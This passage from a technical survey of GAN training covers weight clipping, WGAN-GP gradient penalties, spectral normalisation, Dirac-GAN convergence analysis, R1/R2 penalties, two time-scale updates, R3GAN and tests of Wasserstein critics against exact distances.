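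Arjovsky and colleagues called weight clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". A wide clipping range makes it harder to train the critic to optimality because the weights take a long time to reach their limits, while a narrow range can make gradients vanish in a network with many layers. They kept clipping because it was simple and already worked well, and they encouraged others to find something better.

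### How clipping fails

A few months later, *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) showed how clipping goes wrong and what could replace it. Arjovsky was a co-author.

"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" first tested weight clipping by training clipped critics to optimality on two-dimensional toy data. The "generated" samples were the real data plus Gaussian noise and never changed, so any fault in the result came from the critic. The clipped critics learned very simple surfaces that missed most of the structure of the data, and their weights clustered at the two ends of the permitted range.

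Petzka, Fischer and Lukovnikov (2017), in *On the Regularization of Wasserstein GANs*, explained why so few clipped networks can reach the steepest slope that clipping allows. An optimal critic must reach the Lipschitz limit somewhere, because otherwise scaling it up would increase the difference in scores. They analysed a network of rectifiers whose weights must lie between −c and c. Such a network reaches its steepest possible slope only if every weight after the first layer equals c and all the first-layer weights attached to the same input are identical, either c or −c. Given an image, that critic adds up some pixel values, subtracts the rest and replaces a negative total with zero.

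This doesn't rule out a scaled-down copy of the optimal critic, which would still point the generator in the right direction. But training rewards the largest difference in scores, so a crude, steep critic can beat a well-shaped one with a gentler slope.

The other failure depends on depth. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs can stretch a vector by a factor of at most 512c, which is 5.12 at c = 0.01 and 0.512 at c = 0.001. Over 12 such layers, the largest possible stretch is about 300 million at c = 0.01 and 0.0003 at c = 0.001. Even at c = 0.01, if the weights have random signs, each layer shrinks a typical vector to about 0.23 of its length. The same factors apply to gradients during backpropagation, so a small change in c can make them explode or vanish.

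Gulrajani and colleagues observed this in 12-layer critics trained on the Swiss Roll, a set of points arranged in a spiral. With c = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the gradient either grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They didn't claim that these failures always occur. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their average and spread over the current batch, reduces the problem, and the original WGAN experiments used it in the critic. Even with it, very deep critics with clipped weights often failed to converge. Other limits on the weights, including weight decay, had similar problems.

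### A penalty on the slope

Gulrajani and colleagues left the weights alone and limited the critic's slope directly, by adding a penalty on its gradient with respect to its input. The critic in their method, WGAN-GP, minimises

E_gen[f(x)] − E_real[f(x)] + λ·E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²].

The first two terms are the WGAN loss. For each x̂, the algorithm draws a real sample x, a generated sample x̃ and a random number ε between 0 and 1, then sets x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃, a point on the straight line between x and x̃.

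The target slope of 1 follows from duality. An optimal critic's mean score is higher on real data than on generated data by exactly the transport cost, which is the average distance between the points that the optimal plan matches. Since the critic's slope can't exceed 1, its score must rise by the full distance between each generated point y and its matched real point x. Say they are 4 apart and f(y) = 0, so f(x) = 4. At the midpoint, f can't be above 2, because the midpoint is only 2 away from y, and it can't be below 2, because f then couldn't reach 4 at x. The same argument applies to every other point on the line, so the critic climbs from y to x at a constant slope of 1. No other direction can be steeper, so the gradient points straight at x, and following it moves the generated sample directly towards its real match. The proof assumes that the critic is differentiable on the line and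 that the two points differ.

The algorithm can't check the slope everywhere in a space of thousands of dimensions, so it samples points on lines between real and generated samples, where the slope should be 1 according to this result. However, the optimal transport plan is unknown, so the algorithm pairs real and generated samples at random.

The weight λ = 10 has no such derivation. Gulrajani and colleagues used it in all their experiments because it worked on everything from toy problems to ImageNet. A simple case shows what it does. Put all the real data at one point and all the generated samples at another, a distance d away, and let the critic rise between them at a constant slope s. The loss is −s·d + λ(s − 1)², which is lowest at

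s = 1 + d/(2λ).

With λ = 10, the critic's slope is 1.025 when the points are 0.5 apart and 2 when they are 20 apart. With λ = 1, the slope at a distance of 20 would be 11. The penalty thus lets the slope exceed 1, by more when the generator is further from the data. The best λ therefore depends on the scale of the inputs. In 2025, *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* still tested λ values of 1, 5, 10 and 20.

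The gradient penalty requires each of the critic's scores to depend on a single input. Batch normalisation has to be removed from the critic because it makes the score for one image depend on the other images in the batch. Gulrajani and colleagues recommended layer normalisation instead, which rescales the values within a single sample.

The penalty also adds computation, because updating the critic requires the gradient of a gradient, which takes another forward and backward pass through the network. This update involves second derivatives of the activation functions. Rectifiers caused no trouble, although their slope jumps at zero. But networks with ELU activations, whose slope is continuous but has a kink, failed to train until a smoother function replaced the ELU.

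### Two hundred architectures

To test whether the penalty makes training less sensitive to the choice of network, Gulrajani and colleagues sampled 200 variants of the DCGAN. The variants had 4 to 20 layers in each network, different activation functions and numbers of filters, and normalisation switched on or off. Each variant trained on 32 × 32 ImageNet pictures twice, once as a standard GAN and once as WGAN-GP. They measured success by the Inception score. It comes from a pretrained image classifier and is high when the classifier gives each image a confident label and the labels vary across images. The table shows how many of the 200 exceeded each score with each method, and how many did so with both:

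| Inception score | WGAN-GP | Standard GAN | Both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 200 | 192 | 192 |
| 3.0 | 198 | 111 | 110 |
| 5.0 | 189 | 42 | 42 |
| 7.0 | 109 | 6 | 5 |
| 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 200 architecture variants, 147 passed a score of 5.0 only when trained with WGAN-GP, 42 passed with both methods, 11 with neither and none only with the standard GAN. Six variants passed 7.0 as standard GANs, against 109 with WGAN-GP. The ordinary DCGAN scored 7.24.

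The researchers warned that they had designed the set of architectures to show conditions under which their method succeeds, and that it isn't a representative sample of useful networks. They also ran each method with only one set of recommended optimiser settings, so an architecture that failed might have trained after tuning. The result is strong evidence that WGAN-GP needs less tuning. It isn't evidence that WGAN-GP produces better images when both methods can train the network, and the researchers found comparable quality on equivalent architectures. The two methods also differ in both their loss and the penalty, so the test can't show which was responsible for the result.

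A smaller experiment did separate the effect of the penalty from that of the loss. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, the team trained WGANs with either clipping or the penalty, using the same optimiser and learning rate. The WGAN with the penalty converged faster and reached a better final score. WGAN-GP took longer than a DCGAN to converge in real time, but its score was steadier afterwards. The team also tested four training methods on bedroom images, using a DCGAN and six altered architectures, one with 101 layers in each network. Only WGAN-GP trained all seven with a single set of hyperparameters.

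"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" also describes a text generator, an extreme case of the problem of separate supports. The generator output a probability for each possible character at each of 32 positions, while real text has probability 1 for one character at each position and 0 for the rest. A discriminator can reject generated samples on that difference alone, without learning anything about spelling. A critic with limited slope has to give similar scores to real text and to output very close to it. The generator trained with WGAN-GP learned many letter patterns of English but made frequent spelling errors. Attempts with the standard GAN loss didn't produce comparable results.

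The loss curve remained useful except when the team trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits. The critic then overfitted, its estimates of the distance on training and held-out digits moved apart, and the curve was no longer a reliable guide to the quality of the samples.

The original WGAN-GP loss is still in use almost a decade later. *CANMentor* (2026), a system that detects intrusions on the network connecting a vehicle's electronic controllers, uses it to train a generator.

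### Penalising only slopes above 1

Duality requires the critic's slope to be at most 1, but WGAN-GP also penalizes slopes below 1. Petzka and colleagues argued that this is too strict because the proof that the optimal critic has slope 1 applies to lines between matched points, and random pairing mostly produces unmatched ones. In two or more dimensions, a line between unmatched points can cross regions that no line between matched points passes through, and the optimal critic's slope may be less than 1 in those regions.

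The second reason is that an optimal critic often isn't differentiable at points where the penalty is applied. If all the real data are at 0, half the generated samples are at −1 and the other half are at 1, the best critic is 1 − |x|, which has a sharp peak at the real data. A smooth network has to round off the peak, so its slope must pass through 0 near the top. With λ = 10, the WGAN-GP penalty at that point is 10, although a slope of 0 is well within the Lipschitz limit.

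A one-sided penalty, λ·E[max(0, ‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²], is zero for any slope up to 1. It doesn't have to push the slope up, because the critic is trained to maximize the difference between its average scores for real and generated samples, and a steeper critic can make that difference larger.

On the Swiss Roll with λ = 10, the one-sided penalty produced a good critic and a good generator, and the two-sided penalty produced neither. With λ = 5, the two-sided critic's loss swung widely around zero, while the one-sided critic's loss fell smoothly. The true Wasserstein distance, estimated by matching 500 real points to 500 generated points with the smallest total distance, ended lower and fluctuated less with the one-sided penalty. Reducing λ to 1 made two-sided training stable too.

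Their best Inception scores on CIFAR-10 differed less:

| Penalty weight λ | Two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.78 | 8.02 |
| 5 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| 10 | 7.84 | 7.99 |
| 100 | 7.55 | 7.82 |
| 200 | 7.47 | 7.72 |

The one-sided penalty scored higher in every row, but some of the gaps are small. Scores also varied by up to about 0.1 between sets of images, not counting variation between training runs. With class labels added at λ = 10, the two-sided penalty scored slightly higher, 8.54 to 8.46. At λ = 5, slopes below 1 contributed almost nothing to the two-sided penalty after the early part of training, so the two penalties were then nearly the same.

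Gulrajani and colleagues had compared the two penalties on 174 random architectures. They reported that the two-sided penalty scored higher in 100 trials and the one-sided in 77, although these add up to 177, and that the difference was not statistically significant. Together, the two sets of results suggest that the one-sided penalty is safer if λ may be too large, and that otherwise the choice matters little for image quality.

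### Spectral normalisation

Neither penalty can strictly enforce the Lipschitz limit. The critic may exceed slope 1 whenever the gain in score outweighs the penalty, and nothing restrains it away from the lines along which the algorithm samples points. *Recovering Counterfactual Distributions via Wasserstein GANs* (2026), which uses a critic to estimate how outcomes would have been distributed without a treatment, is therefore wrong to say that the two-sided penalty can "strictly enforce" the limit. The sampled lines also move as the generator changes. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) pointed out that this can make the penalty's effect unstable and proposed limiting the network itself.

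Spectral normalisation relies on the fact that the Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Rectifiers have constant 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. This is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm, σ(W). Spectral normalisation replaces each W with W/σ(W), so every layer has constant 1 and the whole network has a constant of at most 1 at every input.

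Computing σ(W) exactly at every update would be slow, so the method estimates it by power iteration. It starts with a random vector u, multiplies it by the transpose of W and rescales the result to length 1 to get v. It then multiplies v by W and rescales again to get a new u. Each round brings v closer to the direction that W stretches most, so uᵀWv approaches σ(W). Because the weights change little between updates, the method can reuse u from the previous update, and one round per update is enough.

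Spectral normalisation divides a weight matrix by a single number, which leaves the ratios between its singular values unchanged, so the layer can still use many features of its input. Weight clipping tends to produce matrices that respond to only a few. Miyato and colleagues found that, in the first five layers of trained discriminators, the singular values of clipped matrices were concentrated in a few components, while those of spectrally normalised matrices were spread more widely.

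The product of the layer norms can be much larger than the network's slope. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 1 and ⅙, and the next multiplies the results by ⅙ and 1. Each layer has norm 1, so the bound is 1, but together they multiply both inputs by ⅙. The slope of a normalised discriminator may therefore be far below the limit.

The bound also needs a correction for convolutional layers. Miyato and colleagues arranged each layer's filters into an ordinary matrix and normalised it, which ignores how the filters overlap as they slide across the image. They noted that the true norm differs by a fixed factor that depends on stride and padding. A 3 × 3 filter that moves one pixel at a time covers each pixel up to nine times, which can triple the norm. A 4 × 4 filter that moves two pixels at a time can double it. Their standard discriminator had four layers of the first kind and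 three of the second, so the method guarantees only a Lipschitz constant of at most 3⁴ × 2³ = 648. The actual slope is probably far lower, because the layers are unlikely to all reach their maximum on the same input.

"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" (2018) compares the methods by Inception score, where higher is better. On CIFAR-10, a standard GAN scored 7.42 with spectral normalisation and 6.41 with weight clipping. WGAN-GP scored 6.68, but with a different loss, so that comparison is less direct. On STL-10, a more varied set of photographs, WGAN-GP scored slightly higher than spectral normalisation for the same number of generator updates, 8.42 to 8.28. Spectral normalisation took less computation, since it doesn't need the gradient of a gradient, and it worked better at high learning rates, at which WGAN-GP failed. Adding a version of spectral normalisation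 with a learned scale for each layer to WGAN-GP raised its CIFAR-10 score from 6.68 to 7.20.

The Wasserstein distance may not require a limit on the critic's slope everywhere. The proof that a critic's difference in scores can't exceed the transport cost compares only real points with generated ones. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Generalized Implementation of Wasserstein Distance in GANs*, used this to prove a looser form of duality, which requires only that the average squared slope along every line between a real and a generated point is at most 1. The critic can then be steeper on part of a line if it is flatter elsewhere on that line, and its slope has no limit away from the lines. The maximum difference in scores is still W, and the optimal critic still has slope 1 between matched points.

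This justifies the sampling in WGAN-GP better than the original argument does, because the constraint also covers lines between unmatched points. But it supports an upper limit on the critic's average slope along each line, not a target of 1 at every point. When Xu and colleagues replaced the WGAN-GP penalty with one based on the looser condition, the Inception score on CIFAR-10 rose from 7.85 to 7.98, a gain not much larger than the reported spread of about 0.08.

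## Why alternating updates circle, and which penalties stop them

A Wasserstein critic gives the generator a useful gradient however far its samples are from the data. Training can still fail, because each network's update changes the problem the other has to solve. The generator can overshoot the data, turn back and overshoot again without ever settling. Whether this happens depends on how the two updates interact, and changing the distance that the loss measures doesn't prevent it by itself.

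### One point and one slope

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the problem to two numbers. In its Dirac-GAN, all the real data are at 0 and the generator produces a single point, θ. The discriminator's raw output is ψx, a line through 0 with slope ψ. At equilibrium, θ and ψ are both zero, so the generator's point matches the data and the discriminator is flat.

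With the linear loss of the WGAN, the discriminator tries to increase the real score minus the generated score, or 0 − ψθ, and the generator tries to increase ψθ. (Mescheder and colleagues give generated samples the high scores, which only reverses the sign of ψ.) With step size h, one simultaneous update is

θ ← θ + hψ

ψ ← ψ − hθ

where both lines use the old values. Starting from θ = 0.5 and ψ = 0, with h = 0.1, training goes as follows:

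| Step | θ | ψ | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.50 |
| 16 | −0.01 | −0.54 | 0.54 |
| 32 | −0.59 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 63 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| 100 | −0.70 | 0.42 | 0.82 |

The generator reaches the data at about step 16, but the discriminator's slope is then close to its steepest, so the generator overshoots. The slope starts to flatten only after θ has changed sign, and by the time the slope reaches zero, the generator is further from the data than it was at the start.

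The squared distance after a step is (θ + hψ)² + (ψ − hθ)², which equals (1 + h²)(θ² + ψ²). With h = 0.1, the distance therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, about 1.005, at every step, whatever the starting point. A smaller step size makes the spiral tighter, but it still moves outwards.

Near an equilibrium, a matrix maps the current position to the direction of the next update. The real parts of its eigenvalues give the rate at which the distance from equilibrium grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative), and the imaginary parts give the speed of rotation. Here the direction is (ψ, −θ), which is always at a right angle to the line back to equilibrium. The eigenvalues are i and −i, which have zero real part, so the motion is pure rotation. With infinitely small steps, training would circle the equilibrium forever, but finite simultaneous steps move along the circle's tangent and drift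 outwards.

GANs usually update the two networks in turn, so the second network's update uses the first one's new parameters. This stops the distance from the equilibrium from growing, but the parameters still circle it. If the generator moves first in the example above, the distance stays between 0.49 and 0.51 indefinitely. Taking more discriminator steps per generator step only makes the cycle faster, unless the step size is very large.

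The standard GAN loss has the same problem, with eigenvalues of ±i/2. The −log D loss does slightly better because it converges with infinitely small steps. However, the distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so halving the distance takes four times the total time. With simultaneous steps of any fixed size, the −log D loss fails to converge.

A policy can circle too. If its average action is θ, the expert's action is always 0, and the reward is ψ times the action, the expected reward is ψθ. The policy gradient therefore moves θ in the same way as the generator's update.

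### Penalising the slope

In the Dirac-GAN, nothing pulls the slope back to zero once the generator has arrived. A zero-centred gradient penalty does this. It subtracts (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective, which changes its update to

ψ ← ψ − h(θ + γψ).

With γ = 1, the eigenvalues become −0.5 ± 0.87i. Their real part is negative, and over many steps the distance shrinks by an average factor of √0.91 (about 0.954) per step. After 100 steps from the same starting point, the distance is about 0.004, compared with 0.82 for the unpenalised updates.

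The weight matters. With h still at 0.1, the long-run factors are:

| Penalty weight γ | Factor per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 0.954 |
| 2 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.990 |

At γ = 0.1, the penalty only just offsets the outward drift. With a smaller step size, the same penalty would outweigh the drift and the updates would converge, which is why convergence theorems of this kind require small learning rates. At γ = 2, the rotation disappears and the updates behave like ordinary minimisation. At γ = 10, the penalty flattens the discriminator so much that the generator barely moves. Above about γ = 20, each update of the discriminator's slope overshoots zero by more than the last, and training diverges.

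### Why WGAN and WGAN-GP need not converge

The original WGAN limits the critic's slope to between −1 and 1. In the example above, simultaneous updates take about 140 steps to reach that limit. Close to equilibrium the limit has no effect, so the updates are the same as without a penalty, and they rotate.

An optimal critic would always move the generator toward the data, because its slope is −1 when the generator is to the right of the data and 1 when it is to the left. The slope therefore has to jump from one value to the other as the generator crosses 0. A fixed number of critic steps can't produce that jump, because the gradient that trains the critic is proportional to θ and almost vanishes near 0.

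The penalty in WGAN-GP makes training less stable near equilibrium, because its target slope is 1. Suppose the generator sits on the data, the critic's slope is −0.01, γ = 1 and h = 0.1. A zero-centred penalty changes the slope to −0.009. The one-centred penalty, (γ/2)(|ψ| − 1)², changes it to −0.109 and keeps pushing it towards −1, which moves the generator off the data.

The slope then can't change sign until the generator has overshot by more than γ. Until then, a slope with the wrong sign is a local optimum for this straight-line critic, so more gradient steps don't change it. Mescheder and colleagues note that keeping the critic exactly optimal might restore convergence, but here extra steps alone wouldn't make it optimal. A neural network critic can represent a curved function, so it need not get stuck this way.

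Mescheder and colleagues show that WGAN-GP doesn't always converge, which is a weaker claim than saying it fails in practice. They acknowledge that others had used it successfully and leave explaining that success to later research.

### When the data have a density

The Dirac-GAN seems to contradict an earlier proof, in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2017), that the standard GAN converges if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium. The proof covers infinitely small simultaneous updates of both networks and does not assume that the discriminator is ever optimal.

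The usual route to such a proof requires convexity, but they showed that even with linear networks, the loss can be concave in the generator's weights arbitrarily close to equilibrium. The proof still works because the discriminator's raw output is zero at equilibrium, so every generator gets the same loss and the generator's own curvature vanishes. That leaves only the rotation between the two networks and any damping from the discriminator. If that damping covers every relevant direction, and the discriminator's gradient responds to every change in the generator's distribution, all the eigenvalues have negative real parts.

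The damping comes from the curvature of the logarithmic loss. When real and generated samples are spread over the same region, a discriminator with a nonzero slope is confidently wrong as often as it is confidently right, and a confident mistake raises the loss more than an equally confident correct guess lowers it. Training therefore pushes the slope back to zero. The WGAN loss is linear, so mistakes and correct guesses change it equally and there is no damping. In Nagarajan and Kolter's small example, the data are uniform between −1 and 1, the generator multiplies uniform noise by a number a, and the discriminator is wx². The standard GAN converges to a = 1, while the WGAN orbits it.

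The proof assumes either that all generators near equilibrium cover exactly the same points as the data, or that the discriminator satisfies a strong smoothness condition. The Dirac-GAN meets neither condition. When the generator and the data are both at 0, the discriminator's output is ψ × 0, which is 0 for every slope ψ, so the loss does not penalize a steep discriminator.

GANs trained on images probably resemble the Dirac-GAN in this respect. If real images lie on a thin surface, the discriminator's score can slope at right angles to the surface without changing on any real image. The loss doesn't correct that slope, but the generator follows it off the surface.

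Spreading the data out slightly makes the proof apply but doesn't make training practical. If the real and generated points in the Dirac-GAN are replaced by normal distributions with standard deviation σ, the real part of the eigenvalues under the standard loss is −σ²/4, and simultaneous updates converge only if the step size is below 2σ². For σ = 0.1, this limit is 0.02, and halving the distance from equilibrium takes about 55,000 steps with a step size of 0.01. For σ = 0.01, the limit falls to 0.0002.

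The same calculation shows that instance noise, which creates such a spread deliberately, also damps the updates. Near the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN, noise of standard deviation σ has the same effect as a zero-centred penalty of weight σ²/2, and σ = 1.41 removes the rotation. With the linear loss, noise does not damp the updates.

Nagarajan and Kolter add a penalty to the generator's loss, equal to the squared gradient of the game's value with respect to the discriminator's weights. In the Dirac-GAN with linear loss, this penalty is a multiple of θ², so it damps the generator's position instead of the discriminator's slope. It also stabilises the WGAN.

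### R1 and R2

Mescheder and colleagues turned the Dirac-GAN analysis into two penalties for full-sized networks. Write s(x) for the discriminator's raw output. The penalties are

R1 = (γ/2)·E_real[‖∇s(x)‖²]

R2 = (γ/2)·E_gen[‖∇s(x)‖²].

R1 penalises the discriminator's slope at real samples and R2 at generated ones. Both simplify a penalty that Roth and colleagues derived in 2017 as an approximation to instance noise. In the Dirac-GAN, where the slope is ψ everywhere, both reduce to (γ/2)ψ².

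Either penalty supplies the damping that the loss lacks. The curvature of the loss depends only on changes in the discriminator's scores on the data, while the penalty also depends on changes in its slope there, including slopes that point off the surface where the data lie. Mescheder and colleagues proved that with either penalty, both simultaneous and alternating gradient descent converge when started near equilibrium, and that the distance to equilibrium shrinks at least geometrically. Their proof allows the data to lie on a lower-dimensional surface, and the generator's surface need not coincide with it during training.

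The theorem has several conditions:

- It is local. Training must start sufficiently close to equilibrium, and the proof doesn't say how close.
- It covers the realisable case, in which some setting of the generator's weights reproduces the data distribution exactly.
- The learning rate must be small enough, with no general figure for what that means.
- The discriminator must be able to detect any small departure from the data distribution, and the sets of equivalent weights must be smooth.

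It also uses exact gradients, so it leaves out the noise from small batches and the difference between a finite training set and the full distribution.

The 2018 experiments by Mescheder and colleagues fit the theory, though R1 and R2 had only a small advantage on simple data. On four two-dimensional datasets, with six network architectures and each method tuned separately, their estimated final Wasserstein distances were slightly lower than those of WGAN-GP and unpenalised training. The difference was clearer on images, where unpenalised GANs quickly collapsed when trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes or on 1024 × 1024 celebrity portraits, while GANs with R1 trained stably on both.

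Mescheder and colleagues identified two kinds of stable equilibrium that can exist without a penalty, which may explain why the unpenalised GANs worked at all in two dimensions. They did not know when these equilibria exist for high-dimensional data.

### Two learning rates

Another approach keeps the loss unchanged and slows the generator down. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave each network its own learning rate. If the generator changes slowly enough, the discriminator can stay close to its best response to the current generator. They proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium, a point where neither network can reduce its own loss by a small change.

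The theorem requires both learning rates to shrink towards zero, along with the ratio of the generator's rate to the discriminator's. The gradients must be Lipschitz, which rules out ReLU networks. Most importantly, for each fixed generator, the discriminator must converge to an optimum that changes smoothly as the generator changes.

The Dirac-GAN fails that last condition. With the standard loss and θ above zero, a steeper negative slope is always better for the discriminator, so it has no optimum. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator didn't help. Heusel and colleagues suggest that weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, can make the condition hold. In the Dirac-GAN, weight decay on ψ is the same as a zero-centred gradient penalty.

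To measure the effect on images, Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which is still the usual score for image generators. It passes real and generated images through a pretrained classifier, fits a Gaussian to each set of internal features and measures the distance between the two Gaussians:

FID = ‖m − m_real‖² + Tr(C + C_real − 2(C·C_real)^½),

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated features. Lower is better. Unlike the Inception score, it compares the generated images with real ones.

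When the generator and discriminator had separately tuned learning rates, a DCGAN's best FID fell from 21.4 to 12.5 on celebrity faces and from 70.4 to 57.5 on bedrooms. Every run with a single learning rate eventually diverged on both datasets. WGAN-GP's FID on bedrooms fell from 20.5 to 9.5, with one critic update per generator update instead of five.

These results don't test the theorem, however. The learning rates were constant, and in the DCGAN runs the *generator* had the higher one, by a factor of 50 on faces. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate doesn't translate directly into how much one network disturbs the other. That may be right, but then the experiments support tuning two learning rates instead of one and provide little evidence about why it works.

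A discriminator that keeps up with the generator can also harm training, because its gradients can become very steep. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, point out that if its outputs for a real and a generated sample always differ by at least ε, the average slope between the samples is at least ε divided by their distance. With ε = 0.1 and samples 0.001 apart, the slope is at least 100, and this bound grows without limit as the generator improves. One generated sample in such a steep region can dominate the average gradient of its batch and pull many others towards the same real image, which looks like mode collapse. In their two-dimensional test, the steep gradients appeared and disappeared with equal learning rates but persisted with two time-scales.

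### R3GAN

The StyleGAN series, the best-known GANs for generating faces, used R1 in training but also relied on many tricks. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) set out to show that a better loss makes most of these tricks unnecessary. Their model, R3GAN, combines R1 and R2 with a relativistic loss.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, had proposed this loss. The discriminator scores samples in pairs and estimates the probability that the real one is more realistic than the generated one:

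sigmoid(s(x_real) − s(x_gen)).

If a real sample scores 3 and a generated one scores 1, the probability that the real one is more realistic is 0.88. The discriminator tries to raise this probability, and the generator tries to make the generated sample score higher than the real one. In a standard GAN, a successful generator pushes the probabilities of its own samples towards 1 but doesn't change those of the real samples. Jolicoeur-Martineau argued that this makes no sense when half of every batch is known to be generated, because if all the samples look equally real, each should get a probability of ½. The WGAN loss already depends only on the difference between real and generated scores.

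Huang and colleagues adopted the loss for another reason, mode dropping. When real and generated samples are scored separately, a single boundary may divide all the real samples from all the generated ones, and the generator can succeed by moving all its samples anywhere just across it. Comparing generated samples with individual real ones keeps a boundary near each real sample. They cite a 2020 proof that the standard loss has exponentially many bad local minima of this kind and the relativistic loss has none. That proof concerns the shape of the loss and doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds the minimum.

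The relativistic loss, which pairs real and generated samples, does not stop the rotation. In the Dirac-GAN, it differs from the standard loss only by a constant, so the updates are identical and training still circles. Huang and colleagues proved that adding R1 or R2 makes relativistic training converge locally, under nearly the same assumptions as the 2018 theorem.

According to the theorem, one penalty is enough. They tested this on Stacked MNIST, where each image combines three handwritten digits and there are 1,000 possible combinations to reproduce:

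| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | R1 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Relativistic | R1 | Diverged | Diverged |
| Standard | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |

With R1 alone, training diverged early, and for the relativistic loss no R1 weight between 0.1 and 100 prevented it. Each time, the discriminator's gradient exploded at the generated samples. This is compatible with the theorem, which only applies near equilibrium. Early in training, real and generated samples are far apart, and a powerful discriminator can be flat at every real image and extremely steep at the generated ones. R2 penalises the discriminator's gradient at the generated samples.

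The experiment separates instability from missing combinations. The second penalty made training stable, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing combinations. The experiment doesn't fully resolve the concern raised by Thanh-Tung and colleagues that penalties applied only at samples let the discriminator become steep between them. They instead apply a zero-centred penalty along paths from generated to real samples. The R3GAN results suggest that R1 and R2 together are often enough in practice, but there is no proof that they prevent explosions.

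Huang and colleagues then rebuilt StyleGAN2 in stages, training each version on 5 million images from FFHQ, a collection of photographs of faces:

| Version | FID at 256 × 256 |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 |
| Without its tricks | 12.46 |
| With the new loss | 11.65 |
| With a modern residual network | 9.95 |
| With wider, grouped convolutions | 7.05 |

Most of the improvement came from the architecture. The new loss accounts for 0.81 of the 5.41 points gained after removing the tricks. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss's stability allowed them to modernise the networks, but the sequence doesn't include the final architecture with the old loss, so it can't show how much the gain depended on the new loss.

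After full training and tuning, the FID scores were:

| Dataset | R3GAN | StyleGAN2 | Best diffusion model compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, 256 × 256 | 2.75 | 3.78 | 4.98 |
| FFHQ, 64 × 64 | 1.95 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.48 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 | 2.09 | — | 2.23 |

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Those in the table needed 35 to 200 network evaluations per image, while R3GAN needs one. StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN, had lower (better) FID scores on three of these datasets, including 1.52 on ImageNet. But its discriminator uses a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and FID relies on such a classifier too, which can lower the score without making the images better. On ImageNet, R3GAN's samples were slightly less varied than those of many diffusion models, with a recall (the share of real images that its output covers) of 0.59 against about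 0.63.

R3GAN still needs careful settings. Huang and colleagues used initial penalty weights from 0.05 on CIFAR-10 to 150 on the larger faces, and in every experiment they reduced the weight to a tenth of its initial value during training. They also turned off the optimiser's momentum because they expected momentum to worsen the game's dynamics. Applying the penalties only once every eight batches, a shortcut from StyleGAN2, slightly worsened FID on photographs and stopped training from converging on Stacked MNIST. Huang and colleagues did not test R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 × 64 or on generating images from text, where many current systems build on diffusion models, as Shirvani describes.

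## Whether the Wasserstein distance explains the gains

R3GAN reached its scores without a Wasserstein loss, which raises the question of how much the Wasserstein distance contributed to the success of WGANs. According to Arjovsky and colleagues, a well-trained critic approximates the distance, and a generator that follows the critic's gradient reduces it and so produces better samples. But a critic might estimate the distance badly and still give the generator useful gradients, and a generator might reduce the distance without producing better images.

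### Critics against exact distances

A computer can find the exact Wasserstein distance between two finite sets of equal size by pairing their members so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) checked the WGAN-GP critic against this exact distance in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They trained a critic on two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for 300,000 updates, in batches of 64, with no generator. In ordinary training, the critic gets about five updates before the generator changes.

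The gradient penalty lets the critic's slope exceed 1, so they divided the difference between the critic's mean scores on the two sets by the steepest slope they found on the lines between the sets. This normalised estimate was about a tenth of the true distance of 41.21. They varied the penalty weight, batch size, learning rate and architecture, but no setting gave an estimate close to the true distance.

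The test is harsh on critics in two ways. First, a single steep spot can shrink the normalised estimate of a critic that is about right elsewhere. Second, both sets came from CIFAR-10. If they were split at random, they differ only by chance, and a critic could reach the full 41.21 only by memorising individual images. The distance between the underlying distributions would then be zero, so a low estimate is partly what a critic that generalises should give.

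Stanczuk and colleagues avoided the second problem by training a WGAN-GP on a two-dimensional mixture of eight Gaussian clusters, where 1,000 samples are enough to calculate the Wasserstein distance accurately. At the end of training, the true distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss.

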